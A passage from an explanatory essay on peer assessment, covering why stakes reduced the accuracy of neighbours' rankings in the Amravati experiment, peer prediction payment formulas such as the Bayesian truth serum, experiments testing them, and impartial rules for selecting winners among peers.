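If relatives and close friends did not gain from the stakes, something else must explain the loss of accuracy, possibly sabotage. The participants were competing for the extra tickets themselves, so ranking a strong neighbour low improved their own chance of coming first. The researchers measured accuracy on rankings of other people, which both sabotage and favouritism would distort.

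Another possibility is sympathy for the poor. The extra tickets went to whoever came first on income, profits or assets, so an honest report helped the richest member of the group. Participants who thought this unfair could have moved a poorer neighbour up. In the payoff formula, this sympathy would be a positive weight on someone who is neither a friend nor a relative. Hussam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this directly, because any loss of accuracy in a ranking by wealth tends to move poorer people up. They reply that people also ranked family and friends too high, so redistribution can't be the whole explanation. But people did this no more with stakes than without, which weakens the reply.

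The experiment shows that people favour those close to them and that stakes make reports less accurate, but it doesn't establish that favouritism caused the drop in accuracy.

### Payments, publicity and self-reports

Among groups that reported in private with grants at stake, truth payments more than doubled the accuracy of rankings of other people, from 0.12 to 0.26. Summaries of the study usually quote this result, but the increase of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.08, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between slightly below zero and 0.30.

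Combining the private and public groups gives a larger sample but a smaller effect of payments. In the combined groups with stakes, payments raised accuracy by 0.09, with a standard error of 0.05, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If this estimate is right, payments still reversed most of the drop in accuracy caused by stakes. Accuracy in unpaid groups was 0.24 without stakes and 0.13 with them, and payments raised the latter to 0.22.

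It is less clear why the payments worked. If they worked by outweighing the temptation to lie, they should have helped mainly when people had a reason to lie. The combined figures fit this explanation, because payments had no effect without stakes. But in the private groups, payments raised accuracy by almost as much without stakes (0.13) as with them (0.14). Payments may instead have made people in these groups take more care.

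The paid groups also had an extra task that the unpaid groups did not. The researchers calculated payments with a formula that compares a person's answers with those of other people and requires each participant to predict how the others will answer. Participants made these predictions by spreading 20 orange coins across the possible ranks for each neighbour. Thinking about how others see a neighbour might itself improve a ranking, and only a group that did the task without payment could show by how much.

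The participants also did not see the formula. Surveyors told them that honesty would earn more, and they had to take this on trust. An earlier pilot by Rigol and Roth with similar participants had found that such an assurance worked about as well as a payment rule that surveyors explained in full. However, the experiment only shows how people respond to a promise they hear once. If the scheme ran every year, participants would compare their payments with their neighbours' and might look for ways to earn more. Hussam and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They treat the result as evidence that modest payments can improve accuracy, and do not claim to have found the best way of paying.

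Public reporting raised the accuracy of unpaid groups by 0.20 without stakes, but by only 0.02 with stakes, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hussam and colleagues suggest that publicity creates opposing pressures, because a participant's relatives can see whether she supported them and everyone else can see whether she was fair. Both audiences care more when a grant depends on the answer. But the two gains differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, so the difference could also be due to chance.

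The result gives little support to the idea that having assessors rank in public keeps them honest when a prize is at stake. People in Amravati had to go on living next door to those they ranked, so the experiment does not show whether ranking in public would restrain sabotage among competitors who are not neighbours.

Without stakes, groups with both publicity and payment were less accurate than groups with only one of them. Hussam and colleagues conclude that the two may be substitutes, or that payments work less well when others are watching.

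Neither payment nor publicity improved people's reports about themselves, and the estimated effects were close to zero or negative. Without stakes, people's rankings of themselves were somewhat more accurate than a group's ranking of them (0.21 compared with 0.15 in private, unpaid groups). With stakes, the figure for self-rankings fell to 0.16, though the fall may be due to chance. This fits the payoff formula, in which a person's own chance of winning normally counts for more than a friend's, so a payment large enough to stop someone from overrating a relative may be too small to stop them from overrating themselves. An organiser loses little by ignoring self-reports, since they added almost nothing to the neighbours' predictions of returns.

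### How much was at stake

Although the researchers called this treatment "high stakes", the actual stakes were small. The person whom a group ranked highest on a question received one extra ticket. In a group of five with a single grant, this raised that person's chance of winning from 20 in 100 to 21 in 101:

> **21/101 − 20/100 = 0.0079, and 0.0079 × Rs 6,000 ≈ Rs 48**

In a group with two grants, the same ticket was worth about Rs 80. Four questions carried extra tickets, so someone who came first on all four in a group with one grant gained about Rs 185 in expected winnings. The reward for honesty averaged about Rs 100 over the whole exercise, or Rs 25 a question.

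An assessor who wanted to help a relative stood to gain much less than Rs 48, because her ranking was only one of several. Suppose her report decided who came first one time in four, and she valued a cousin's winnings half as much as her own. Lying for the cousin was then worth Rs 6 to her. On these assumptions, Rs 25 for honesty should have been more than enough, if lying would have lost her most of it.

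But the participants couldn't make this calculation, because the surveyors didn't tell them how many extra tickets were available until all the rankings were finished. Someone who guessed that first place would raise a person's tickets from 20 to 40 would have valued it at Rs 800. With the same assumptions about her influence and her feelings for her cousin, the lie would have seemed worth Rs 100. So the researchers don't know how much participants thought they were giving up by being honest, even though they know how much they offered for honesty.

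This makes it hard to apply the result to larger prizes. Suppose a lender gives the whole grant to the person ranked highest. First place then raises that person's chance of winning from 20% to 100%, which is worth Rs 4,800, about a hundred times as much as the extra ticket. If honesty payments had to grow in proportion, each assessor would need Rs 2,500 per ranking. Paying five assessors would cost Rs 12,500, more than twice the value of the grant.

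Payments may not need to grow that fast. Many people dislike lying whatever they could gain from it, as the envelope experiment suggested, and the participants in Amravati may have imagined a much larger prize than one ticket. Still, doubling the prize at Threadless made entrants harsher towards each other, and no result from Amravati shows that a payment of Rs 25 would keep people honest when the prize is worth thousands. Hussam and colleagues argue that honesty payments are cheap, because they spent Rs 17,000 on the ranking of returns, or about Rs 38 for each of roughly 450 grants. But nothing depended on how people answered that question.

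A lender could keep the stakes low by using the rankings only to adjust the odds in a lottery, as the researchers did. Small payments would then more easily outweigh the temptation to lie, but most of the money would still go to people whom their neighbours had not ranked first.

### Elites in Indonesia and new acquaintances in Ghana

Governments and charities that let communities choose who receives aid have usually worried about elite capture, where local leaders direct the benefits to themselves and their associates. *Does elite capture matter?* (Alatas and colleagues, 2019) examined this in Indonesian welfare programmes and concluded that it was not a significant concern. Hussam and colleagues contrast this with their own finding that ordinary participants misreport to favour family and friends instead of local elites.

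The two findings are compatible, because if each member of a group moves a different cousin up the list, the ranking becomes less accurate even though the leaders gain nothing. An audit that compared only how much leaders and other residents received would miss this. But relatives in Amravati were not favoured more when the stakes were higher, so it is uncertain how much aid this favouritism redirects when the rankings decide who gets it.

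A trial in Ghana may help to separate favouritism from self-interest. The government's Enterprise Grow Programme offers grants, advice and networking to firms with 6 to 30 employees. *Market-based Information to Predict Small Firms' Marginal Returns to Capital* (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, 2024), the trial's registration, describes groups of up to six entrepreneurs who rank one another on past and future sales, profits and employment. In about two-thirds of the groups, the entrepreneurs hear that whoever the others rank highest will have a better chance of a grant. Half of the entrepreneurs in those groups also hear that the organisers will use a rule that prevents their rankings of themselves from influencing who gets the grant.

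According to the registration, this rule does not stop people from misreporting to help their friends. So if the rule restores most of the lost accuracy, self-interest was probably the main problem. If accuracy stays low, and is lowest among entrepreneurs with close ties to others in their group, favouritism becomes the more likely explanation. The trial also pays the entrepreneur whose ranking of past performance comes closest to the true order, which is an incentive participants can understand.

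*Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information* (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, March 2026), the first report, covers what 333 entrepreneurs knew about each other after training together and, about seven months later, holding 20-minute conversations. Their average rankings of each other were clearly related to education, business size and profitability. The report gives no results on stakes, the rule or the payments. Awadey and colleagues are waiting for follow-up surveys to establish whether the entrepreneurs can also predict who will do well.

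Members of the Ghanaian groups also know each other less well than those in Amravati do. Only 14% of the pairs had known each other before the programme, and most of those were little more than acquaintances. Favouritism may therefore be weaker in Ghana than among the Amravati neighbours, who often visited each other's homes, even if people there would favour a cousin in their group.

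## Paying for truthful reports when the truth cannot be checked

The surveyors in Amravati promised people extra money for honest rankings, although nobody could check whether a ranking was honest. They calculated the payments by peer prediction, which compares an assessor's report with other people's and pays by a formula designed to make honesty worthwhile. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 such formulas in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, found sparse and generally weak evidence that they make reports more accurate, and could not yet recommend them for policy or business.

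### Paying for agreement

The simplest formula pays two assessors when their reports match. In the earlier example with a £10 payment, this gave each assessor a reason to be honest, because half of all proposals were strong and assessors judged correctly nine times in ten. The formula fails when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose that one proposal in ten is strong and that assessors judge correctly eight times in ten. If a proposal strikes an assessor as strong, there is only a 31% chance that she is right, because most such impressions come from misjudged weak proposals. There is a 38% chance that an honest partner will also say "strong". She can therefore expect £3.85 from reporting her impression and £6.15 from saying "weak". The scheme pays her more to withhold the impressions that the funder needs to find the rare strong proposals.

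Specialist knowledge has the same problem. Lehmann describes an image-labelling game in which two players score when their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores high if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted, even if most people gave a different one.

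The method relies on people's opinions affecting how they expect others to answer. In the grant example, an assessor who thinks "strong" expects 38% of the others to say "strong", while one who thinks "weak" expects only 22% to say it. The group's average prediction must fall between these figures. The first assessor should therefore expect "strong" to be more common than the group predicts, and the second should expect the same of "weak". Each does best by reporting what they think.

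> **Score for an answer = logarithm of (share of people who gave it ÷ average share that people predicted)**

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose that a large group of honest assessors reads the proposal. If it is strong, 80% of them say "strong", the average prediction of that share is 34%, and the answer "strong" scores 0.85. If it is weak, 20% say "strong", the average prediction is 24%, and the same answer scores −0.19. The assessor with the strong impression has a 31% chance of being right, so her expected score is 0.13 if she reports it honestly and −0.31 if she says "weak". The full method also scores her prediction for accuracy.

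People seem to use their own opinions as evidence about other people's opinions. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite a classic experiment that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many other students would do the same.

However, Prelec's proof requires a large group, and how large depends on beliefs the organiser cannot see. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three people in which an honest person can expect to lose 0.45 points and a liar to gain 0.30. A person who predicts that nobody or everybody will give a particular answer can also receive an unlimited penalty. These are serious drawbacks for peer mechanisms, which often have only a few assessors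 per contestant.

### The robust version

Witkowski and Parkes solved both problems for questions with two possible answers. Their robust Bayesian truth serum works with as few as three people, and no score is ever negative. To score an assessor, the organiser chooses two other assessors, a reference and a peer, and then follows four steps:

1. The assessor gives an information report, which states whether the proposal struck her as "high" or "low".
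2. She also gives a prediction report, which states the share of assessors she expects to say "high", from 0 to 1.
3. The organiser takes the reference's prediction and moves it up if the assessor said "high" or down if she said "low". The size of the move is the distance from the reference's prediction to 0 or to 1, whichever is nearer. The result is the shadow prediction.
4. The organiser scores the shadow prediction and the assessor's own prediction against the peer's information report. A prediction of *y* earns 2*y* − *y*² points if the peer said "high" and 1 − *y*² points if the peer said "low".

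Suppose the reference predicted 0.6. The nearer end of the scale is 1, which is 0.4 away, so the shadow prediction becomes 1.0 after a "high" report and 0.2 after a "low" one. The assessor judged the proposal "high" and thinks the peer will say "high" with probability 0.7.

| Assessor's report | Shadow prediction | Points if the peer says "high" | Points if the peer says "low" | Expected points |
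|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" (honest) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| "Low" (a lie) | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

An honest report earns the assessor 0.16 points more than a lie. She earns separate points for her own prediction, which don't depend on whether she says "high" or "low", and she maximises those by predicting honestly too.

The 0.7 is the probability she would give if she knew that the reference had predicted 0.6. It is higher than 0.6 because the reference based that prediction on only one impression, and her own "high" impression is further evidence. A "low" impression would have brought her probability below 0.6. Witkowski and Parkes prove that her impression shifts her probability in this way whatever the reference thought of the proposal, so she can tell that honesty is best without seeing the reference's prediction.

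The scoring formula turns this difference into money. On average, a prediction loses points equal to the square of its distance from the assessor's true belief. The shadow prediction of 1.0 is 0.3 away from her belief and loses 0.09 points, while 0.2 is 0.5 away and loses 0.25. The difference is again 0.16.

Witkowski and Parkes give an example in which 70% of cases are good, good cases make a "high" impression 80% of the time, and bad ones do so 10% of the time. Averaged over everything the other two people might have seen, an honest "high" earns 0.79 points and a false "low" earns 0.66. In an earlier technical report, they moved the reference's prediction only half as far, which would halve the gain in the example above to 0.08.

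The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common good proposals are and how often they make a good impression, and that everyone updates those beliefs correctly. The organiser doesn't need to know what the beliefs are. Good and bad proposals must differ in how often they impress people, and neither kind may always produce the same impression. The proof also assumes that each assessor wants only to maximise her expected payment. Even then, truthful reporting is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

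### When a lie also pays

The assumption that assessors care only about payment is hard to defend in a competition. According to Lehmann, cases in which people also care about the final decision are a separate problem and need different mechanisms. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) gives conditions under which payments can still produce honest reports when the combined result affects how much people gain by lying. The obvious remedy is to raise the payments until they outweigh the gain from lying.

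Suppose the assessor in the table would gain Rs 48 for certain by lying, which is what one extra lottery ticket was worth to a member of an Amravati group with a single grant. Honesty earns her only 0.16 points more, so each point must be worth at least Rs 300:

> **Rs 48 ÷ 0.16 = Rs 300 per point**

At that rate, she can expect Rs 210 for an honest information report and Rs 162 for a false one. The organiser spends far more than Rs 48 to offset a Rs 48 incentive to lie, because assessors receive most of the payment whether or not they are honest. In Witkowski and Parkes's own example, the gain from honesty is slightly smaller, so each point would have to be worth about Rs 380.

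The required payment can be much larger, because the number of points at stake depends on how far the assessor's impression moves her belief away from the reference's prediction:

> **Gain from honesty = 4 × size of the shift × change in belief**

In the table this is 4 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.16. Now suppose the contestant is a favourite. The reference predicts that 95% of assessors will say "high", and the assessor's good impression raises her probability to 0.97. The shift is only 0.05 and the change in belief is 0.02, so honesty gains her 0.004 points. Each point would have to be worth Rs 12,000 to offset the same Rs 48. The payments are therefore weakest for a contestant whom everyone admires, and the designers at Threadless marked down their strongest rivals most.

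How the organiser converts points into rewards also matters. Suppose the organiser gives a bonus to everyone whose information report earns at least 0.3 points. The honest assessor in the table gets the bonus only if the peer says "high", which has a 70% chance of happening. If she lies, she earns either 0.36 or 0.96 points, so she always gets the bonus.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues study this problem in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025). The problem arises whenever people care more about a letter grade or winning a tournament than about their average score. They found no existing formula that keeps people honest in such cases without strong assumptions. One fix is to use the points as the chance of winning a fixed prize, so the honest assessor has a 70% chance and the liar 54%. But a lottery adds luck, which weakens the link between an assessor's care and her reward.

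Zhang and colleagues also propose a formula for assessors who answer many questions that each have two possible answers. The organiser fixes in advance how many times each answer may appear in an assessor's reports and changes any excess answers at random, so nobody gains by giving the popular answer too often. In their tests, this formula preserved more of the link between effort and reward than the other repairs.

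### What happened when people received the payments

Weaver and Prelec tested the original serum with questionnaires that asked people which brands, historical figures and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of these was lying or mistaken. In two experiments, with 133 and 117 participants, some people also earned 10 or 25 cents for each item they claimed to recognise.

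| Share of invented items that people claimed to recognise | Without serum payments | With serum payments |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no reward for claims | 20% | 14% |
| First experiment, 10 cents per claim | 42% | 14% |
| Second experiment, no reward for claims | 24% | 13% |
| Second experiment, 25 cents per claim | 55% | 16% |

The serum almost cancelled the effect of paying people to exaggerate. Participants under the serum claimed to recognise real items about as often as people who were not paid to exaggerate, so it had not simply made them reluctant to say they recognised anything.

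Participants did not see the formula. The researchers told them that an MIT professor had invented a method of rewarding honesty and that the journal *Science* had published it. To find out whether people were responding to the payments or only to this assurance, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the payments without any explanation. These people made false claims less often as they went through the questionnaire and saw what each answer earned.

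In a fourth experiment, people who had signed a solemn oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those who received serum payments. Both groups earned money for each claim. In a fifth, people voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to an arts agency. The share in favour was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical, but serum payments reduced the hypothetical share to 47%. Weaver and Prelec note that an earlier experiment of this kind had found only a partial correction.

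These results are good evidence that the payments can make people more careful and less boastful. They are weaker evidence about how rivals would assess each other, because participants reported on themselves and their answers did not affect who won a prize for merit. The researchers also set the rewards so that honesty would earn more than lying. In the first experiment, claiming everything would have gained a typical participant about $4.17, while the chance of a $25 bonus for high scores was worth $8.33. A funder would have to estimate how much people could gain by lying, which might be thousands of times more.

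The first experiment also illustrates why the other assessors' behaviour matters. Participants who earned money for claims and received no serum payments claimed to recognise 42% of the invented items. They exaggerated more than they predicted, so the formula would have scored claiming to recognise an invented item higher than admitting ignorance. In the other groups, which claimed to recognise 14 to 20% of the invented items, the formula penalised false claims.

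No payment can correct a sincere mistake. More than half of the people who received serum payments in the second experiment said they recognised the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they were thinking of "interjection".

*Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) reports the test closest to a peer mechanism. The researchers asked farmers in India about their neighbours and told them that the answers would determine cash prizes. Without payments for accuracy, the farmers lied in favour of family and friends. Payments improved the reports, and peer prediction did about as well as a rule that later checked the reports against facts. This pilot led the researchers to rely on a simple assurance in Amravati.

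Roth and Rigol also checked whether the assurance was true. They estimated what each farmer believed about the other farmers' answers and calculated that honest reports would have maximised the farmers' expected payoffs under the robust serum. The result is reassuring, but depends on how they modelled beliefs they could not observe directly.

### Trick or treat

As in the £10 example, an uninformative equilibrium can pay better than honesty. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that the truthful equilibrium typically doesn't have the highest expected payoff. The optimistic view is that people will be honest anyway, because honesty is the natural choice and they can't easily coordinate on anything else.

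Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, tested this view in 2014 with about 2,000 paid online workers, who played children visiting a house on Halloween. There are two types of house. One gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each player by comparing the players' claims. The same three or four players repeated the game for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw the full table of payments and a summary of the others' earlier claims.

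In the first version, each player earned $1.50 if both claimed M&M's and $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears. Players would have earned an average of $0.91 if everyone had been honest. The second version paid $1.50 for either match. The third and fourth used more complicated rules to make unanimous claims unattractive.

| Payment rule | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended with everyone honest |
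|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's pay most | About 46% on "M&M's" | About 5% |
| Matching pays, both sweets pay the same | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Four players, each gains by breaking a unanimous claim | Under 5% on a three-to-one split, 11% on random claims | None |
| Four players, unanimous claims pay $0.15 and honesty $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

The last two rules stopped most players from settling on one sweet but did not make them report honestly. Many seem to have experimented or answered at random because the payments were hard to follow. By contrast, two-thirds of the workers who received a flat $0.90 a round reported honestly throughout.

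Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than scheming. The comparison with flat pay is less clear than it looks, because the workers on flat pay played alone, had nothing to gain by lying and had no earlier claims to imitate. It doesn't suggest that competitors would be honest if an organiser paid them a fixed fee.

The experiment tested an older formula than the robust serum, but it shows how easily people can abandon honesty once they understand a payment rule and see each other's answers. Weaver and Prelec's participants could do neither, because they received only a brief assurance, answered dozens of different questions and did not see how individual participants had answered.

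Explaining a formula can also backfire when people work alone. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, asked people to report a probability they had already been told, and paid them by a related scoring rule. When the researchers explained the incentives clearly, more than 40% of reports were wrong. An organiser may therefore get better reports by hiding the formula, but people competing for grants or promotions will probably want to know how their reports affect what they earn.

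### Which equilibria last

Formulas that compare reports across several proposals can make it less profitable for assessors to agree without judging the proposals. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) analyses one such formula, by Dasgupta and Ghosh. The formula pays an assessor for agreeing with another assessor about a proposal, and subtracts a payment if the first assessor's report also matches what the other said about an unrelated proposal. Two assessors who always say "strong" match both times and earn nothing.

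This also removes the penalty for a minority view. In the earlier grant example, the assessor who thinks the proposal is strong has a 38% chance of matching her partner if she says so. Her partner calls 26% of unrelated proposals "strong", so honesty earns her an average of 0.12 times the payment for a match. If she says "weak" instead, she matches 62% of the time, but her partner calls 74% of unrelated proposals "weak", so lying loses her the same amount on average.

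This calculation and the proof for the robust serum both assume that an impression is either "high" or "low". Frongillo and colleagues question this assumption, because real assessors form finer judgements and have to decide where to draw the line. That line can shift over time.

Suppose essay quality follows a bell curve, each grader perceives it with some error, and perceived quality averages 0. A teacher asks graders to call an essay "high" if it seems better than 0.1. One grader perceives an essay as 0.11. Because an above-average impression is likely to be partly error, she expects another grader's impression to be closer to the average, with only a 48% chance of exceeding 0.1. If the scheme pays for agreement, she should say "low". Once graders with impressions just above 0.1 do this, the effective standard rises, perhaps to 0.13 and then to 0.16, until everyone calls every essay "low".

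An equilibrium is stable if people return to it after a small disturbance. When the scheme pays for agreement, the only informative standard in this example is exactly 0, and it is unstable. The same standard is stable under the Dasgupta–Ghosh formula and the robust serum. The empty equilibria still exist under both, but they are unstable.

This favours the more elaborate formulas, but the organiser can't choose the standard. On a bell curve, graders end up calling half the essays "high" and half "low". If a funder wanted "high" to mean the best tenth of proposals, assessors would drift towards calling every above-average proposal "high". Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more categories, such as low, medium and high, and letting the organiser convert them into a final decision. In their model, this gives the organiser a wider choice of stable standards.

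Stability in this model concerns graders who adjust a few at a time, each responding to what the others currently do, so it doesn't protect a scheme from people who agree on a strategy in advance. Frongillo and colleagues also mention the well-known problem that graders can base their reports on something irrelevant, such as an essay's first word. Their reports would then match on the same essay and differ between essays, as honest reports do, without anyone reading past the first word.

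### Being paid to report a colleague

So far, the calculations have assumed that offering people more money for a report makes them more willing to give it. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, found a case in which it made them less willing. In a telephone survey, 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education in 151 schools answered confidential questions about whether their colleagues had been absent. Fiorin offered some of them, chosen at random, money for each absent colleague they reported. Fiorin also told some employees that the ministry might see their answers and what penalties absentees could face, and guaranteed others that the ministry would not see their answers.

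When colleagues could face punishment, 15% of employees reported an absence without a reward and only 10% did so with one. When colleagues were safe, rewards raised the share from 6% to 12%. The same reward therefore increased reporting when it could not harm colleagues and reduced it when it could. Without rewards, employees reported more absence when the ministry might act, so they did care about it.

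In later interviews, 42% of employees said reporting absent colleagues was wrong, and 69% said it was wrong to do so for money. Rewards did not make the reports less accurate. With or without rewards, colleagues absent during unannounced visits to the schools were three times more likely to be reported than those present.

The official payment and the discomfort of lying are separate terms in the payoff formula, but Fiorin's result suggests that payment can itself cause discomfort when an honest report hurts someone. An assessor who would willingly tell a funder that a colleague's bid is poor might keep quiet, or praise the bid, if the funder paid for the assessment.

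The comparison with peer prediction has limits. Fiorin paid only for reports of absence, so employees could earn the money only by accusing a colleague. A peer prediction formula pays for honest praise as well as honest criticism, and assessors may not see it as payment for harming a colleague. Apart from the reward, the Afghan employees also gained nothing from a colleague's punishment, whereas a contestant can gain from a rival's failure. The finding is most relevant where assessors work closely together and a bad report has serious consequences, as in decisions about promotion or dismissal.

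### Rewards for matching the consensus

Merrifield and Saari's proposal for telescope time uses a simpler reward. Applicants move up a few places if their rankings come close to the combined list. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used the same idea in a 2013 pilot, in which grant applicants in one engineering programme each reviewed seven rival proposals. A ranking close to the consensus could move the applicant's own proposal up.

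The reward has practical advantages over the truth serums. Applicants can understand it and don't have to predict what others will say, and it costs the funder no money. Its value also grows with the prize. If marking down one rival would gain an applicant one place, losing a two-place bonus is a deterrent whether the grant is worth £10,000 or £1 million.

But it is a form of payment for agreement, and it discourages the same minority opinions. The applicant described earlier, who moved one strong rival from second place to last in a list of eight, still scored 0.625 for agreement. An honest applicant would get the same score if she believed that the proposal everyone else placed seventh was the best, ranked it first, and otherwise agreed with the consensus. That proposal would rise six places, and six others would fall by one.

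With a threshold of 0.6, both applicants earn the bonus, so the reward doesn't deter the saboteur. With a threshold of 0.7, both lose it, and the honest applicant can earn it only by ranking the unusual proposal lower than she thinks it deserves. If others who admire the proposal do the same, the funder may never learn that it had supporters. Close agreement between applicants would not show that the reward had worked, because they can agree as readily by playing safe and guessing the consensus as by judging honestly.

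Rewarding assessors for matching a consensus does less harm when they expect the consensus to be better informed than they are. Lehmann describes a randomised trial in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some earned more the closer their forecasts came to those of a separate team of expert forecasters. They were more accurate than participants without such incentives, and about as accurate as participants paid according to the actual outcomes. They probably assumed that the experts would be close to the truth, so the best way to match them was to look for the right answer.

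That condition often fails in a competition between specialists. An applicant who knows a rival's method well may have good reason to think the consensus is wrong, and she may be the only assessor who can explain why. The reward also lets each applicant's report affect the position of her own proposal, so the rule is no longer impartial.

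## Rules that remove the assessor's own stake, and checks for manipulation

An impartial rule removes the gain from marking down a rival, whereas a bonus for matching the consensus is only meant to outweigh it. *Impartial Peer Review*, by Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues, formally defines a rule for grant applicants as impartial if the ratings an applicant gives cannot change that applicant's own chance of a grant, whatever the others report.

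Under an impartial rule, an applicant's ratings may still change which of the others win. An impartial rule can also choose badly, since drawing the winners by lot is impartial.

Many organisers leave out self-ratings, which stops people from voting for themselves but doesn't make a rule impartial. In the three-person example, nobody could nominate themselves, yet *c* still gained by leaving *b* off the ballot. Similarly, if two bids have average scores of 5.0 and 5.2 and only one can win, whoever wrote the weaker bid gains as much by lowering the rival's average by 0.3 as by raising her own by the same amount.

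### Choosing winners from another group

The best-known impartial rule divides the contestants into groups that judge each other. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, describe a random version:

1. The organiser assigns each contestant at random to one of two or more groups.
2. The organiser decides how many winners each group will have before looking at any reports. If the prizes don't divide evenly, a random draw decides which groups get an extra one.
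3. Contestants assess each other, and the organiser discards every report about someone in the assessor's own group.
4. In each group, the prizes go to the people whom the other groups rated highest.

A contestant's report can therefore affect only who wins in the other groups. UKRI's two pools of applicants work the same way. This would fail if a funder ranked both pools in one list by score, because applicants could then move their own bids up the list by marking down everyone in the other pool.

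The drawback is that good contestants may land in the same group. Suppose six people compete for two prizes. The organiser splits them at random into two groups of three, and each group picks one winner from the other. Even if everybody judges accurately and honestly, the second-best contestant loses 40% of the time, because two of the five other places are in the best contestant's group.

| How the draw falls | Chance | Winners |
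|---|---|---|
| The best two are in different groups | 60% | Best and second best |
| The best two are together, without the third best | 30% | Best and third best |
| The best three are together | 10% | Best and fourth best |

The rule can do worse when there is one prize and few nominations. Suppose there are two groups and only one contestant receives a nomination. The nomination counts only if it comes from the other group, which happens half the time, and the winner comes from the nominee's group half the time, so the nominee wins about one time in four. Alon and colleagues prove that the two-group rule never does worse than this on average, so its winners have, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular contestants. With more prizes and a suitable number of groups, the loss shrinks towards zero.

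### Refinements for grant review

A fixed number of winners per group is wasteful when one group is much stronger. In *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016) let assessors from other groups decide how many winners each group gets. Each assessor must divide one whole point among contestants in other groups, and a group's share of all the points determines its share of the prizes. Assessors therefore can't change their own group's share.

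In one of their examples, 18 people in three groups compete for six prizes, and everyone agrees that four of the best six are in one group and two are in another. If each group gets two prizes, two of the best six lose to members of the weakest group. If people outside each group decide its share instead, the groups get four, two and no prizes, and all of the best six win.

This refinement needs at least three groups. With only two, each group gives all its points to the other, so the shares depend only on group size. If the organiser of the six-person contest used three pairs instead, the best two contestants would share a pair only 20% of the time. Suppose the assessors divide their points evenly between the best two whenever they can. When the best two share a pair, they receive four of the six points, which entitles the pair to 1.33 prizes. A lottery rounds this up to two prizes a third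 of the time and down to one otherwise. The second best contestant therefore loses about 13% of the time instead of 40%.

Aziz and colleagues simulated a larger competition, modelled on the NSF pilot, with 130 proposals, four groups and 30 grants. Compared with funding the highest-rated proposals, their rule funded about one more proposal from outside the true top 30 on average, and two more at worst. The comparison assumed that everyone reviewed honestly under both rules, so it measures the accuracy lost by making the rule impartial but leaves out any benefit from preventing dishonest reviews. It also assumed that all reviewers were trying to recover the same true ranking, which may not suit fields where experts disagree about what is good.

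Kurokawa and colleagues avoid groups altogether. Suppose a funder has *k* grants and each applicant reviews *m* proposals. The funder lists the *k* highest-rated proposals and adds any whose authors could have reached the top *k* by giving zero to everyone they reviewed. There can be at most *m* of these. The funder then draws the winners at random from this wider pool, in such a way that each proposal in the pool has the same chance:

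> **Chance of a grant = k ÷ (k + m)**

The pool already includes every applicant who could have lied their way into the top *k*, so lying gains them nothing. Applicants can still change the size of the pool by marking down others in it. To keep this from affecting anyone's chance, the funder sometimes makes no awards. With 26 grants and seven reviews each, roughly the scale of the NSF pilot, every proposal in the pool, including the best one, has a 79% chance of being funded. If nobody outside the top 26 could have lied their way in, the funder awards nothing 21% of the time. Kurokawa and colleagues point out that the funder could instead award somewhat fewer grants each time without changing any applicant's chance.

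### What no impartial rule can do

Some of these drawbacks are unavoidable. Suppose Ana and Ben nominate each other for a single prize, and the organiser's rule, which involves no randomness, picks Ana. If Ben withdraws his nomination, impartiality requires that he still lose. Ana then wins with no nominations, although Ben has the only one.

Alon and colleagues prove that if contestants may abstain and the number of prizes is fixed, every impartial rule without randomness sometimes gives no prize to the only person anyone nominated. Adding prizes doesn't fix this, even if all but one contestant wins.

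In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) studied contests in which everyone must nominate exactly one other person. They too used partitions, to build rules under which contestants have fairly similar influence and face similar requirements for winning. But they found that no impartial rule can guarantee both that a person whom everyone else nominates wins and that nobody wins without a nomination, though both demands are modest. If ballots are secret, so that the organiser can't use the voters' identities, the only impartial rule without randomness gives the prize to the same person however people vote.

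Randomness helps because a rule can keep a contestant's chance of winning the same, whoever they nominate, without fixing it at 0% or 100%. In the example of Ana and Ben, the organiser can toss a coin. If Ben withdraws his nomination, he keeps his 50% chance, even though he is now the only person with a nomination. Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, found a rule whose winner has, on average, at least half as many nominations as the most popular contestant, and no impartial rule can guarantee more. Under their rule, the organiser goes through the contestants in random order, compares each newcomer with the current leader, and counts the nominations a person makes only once that person can no longer win.

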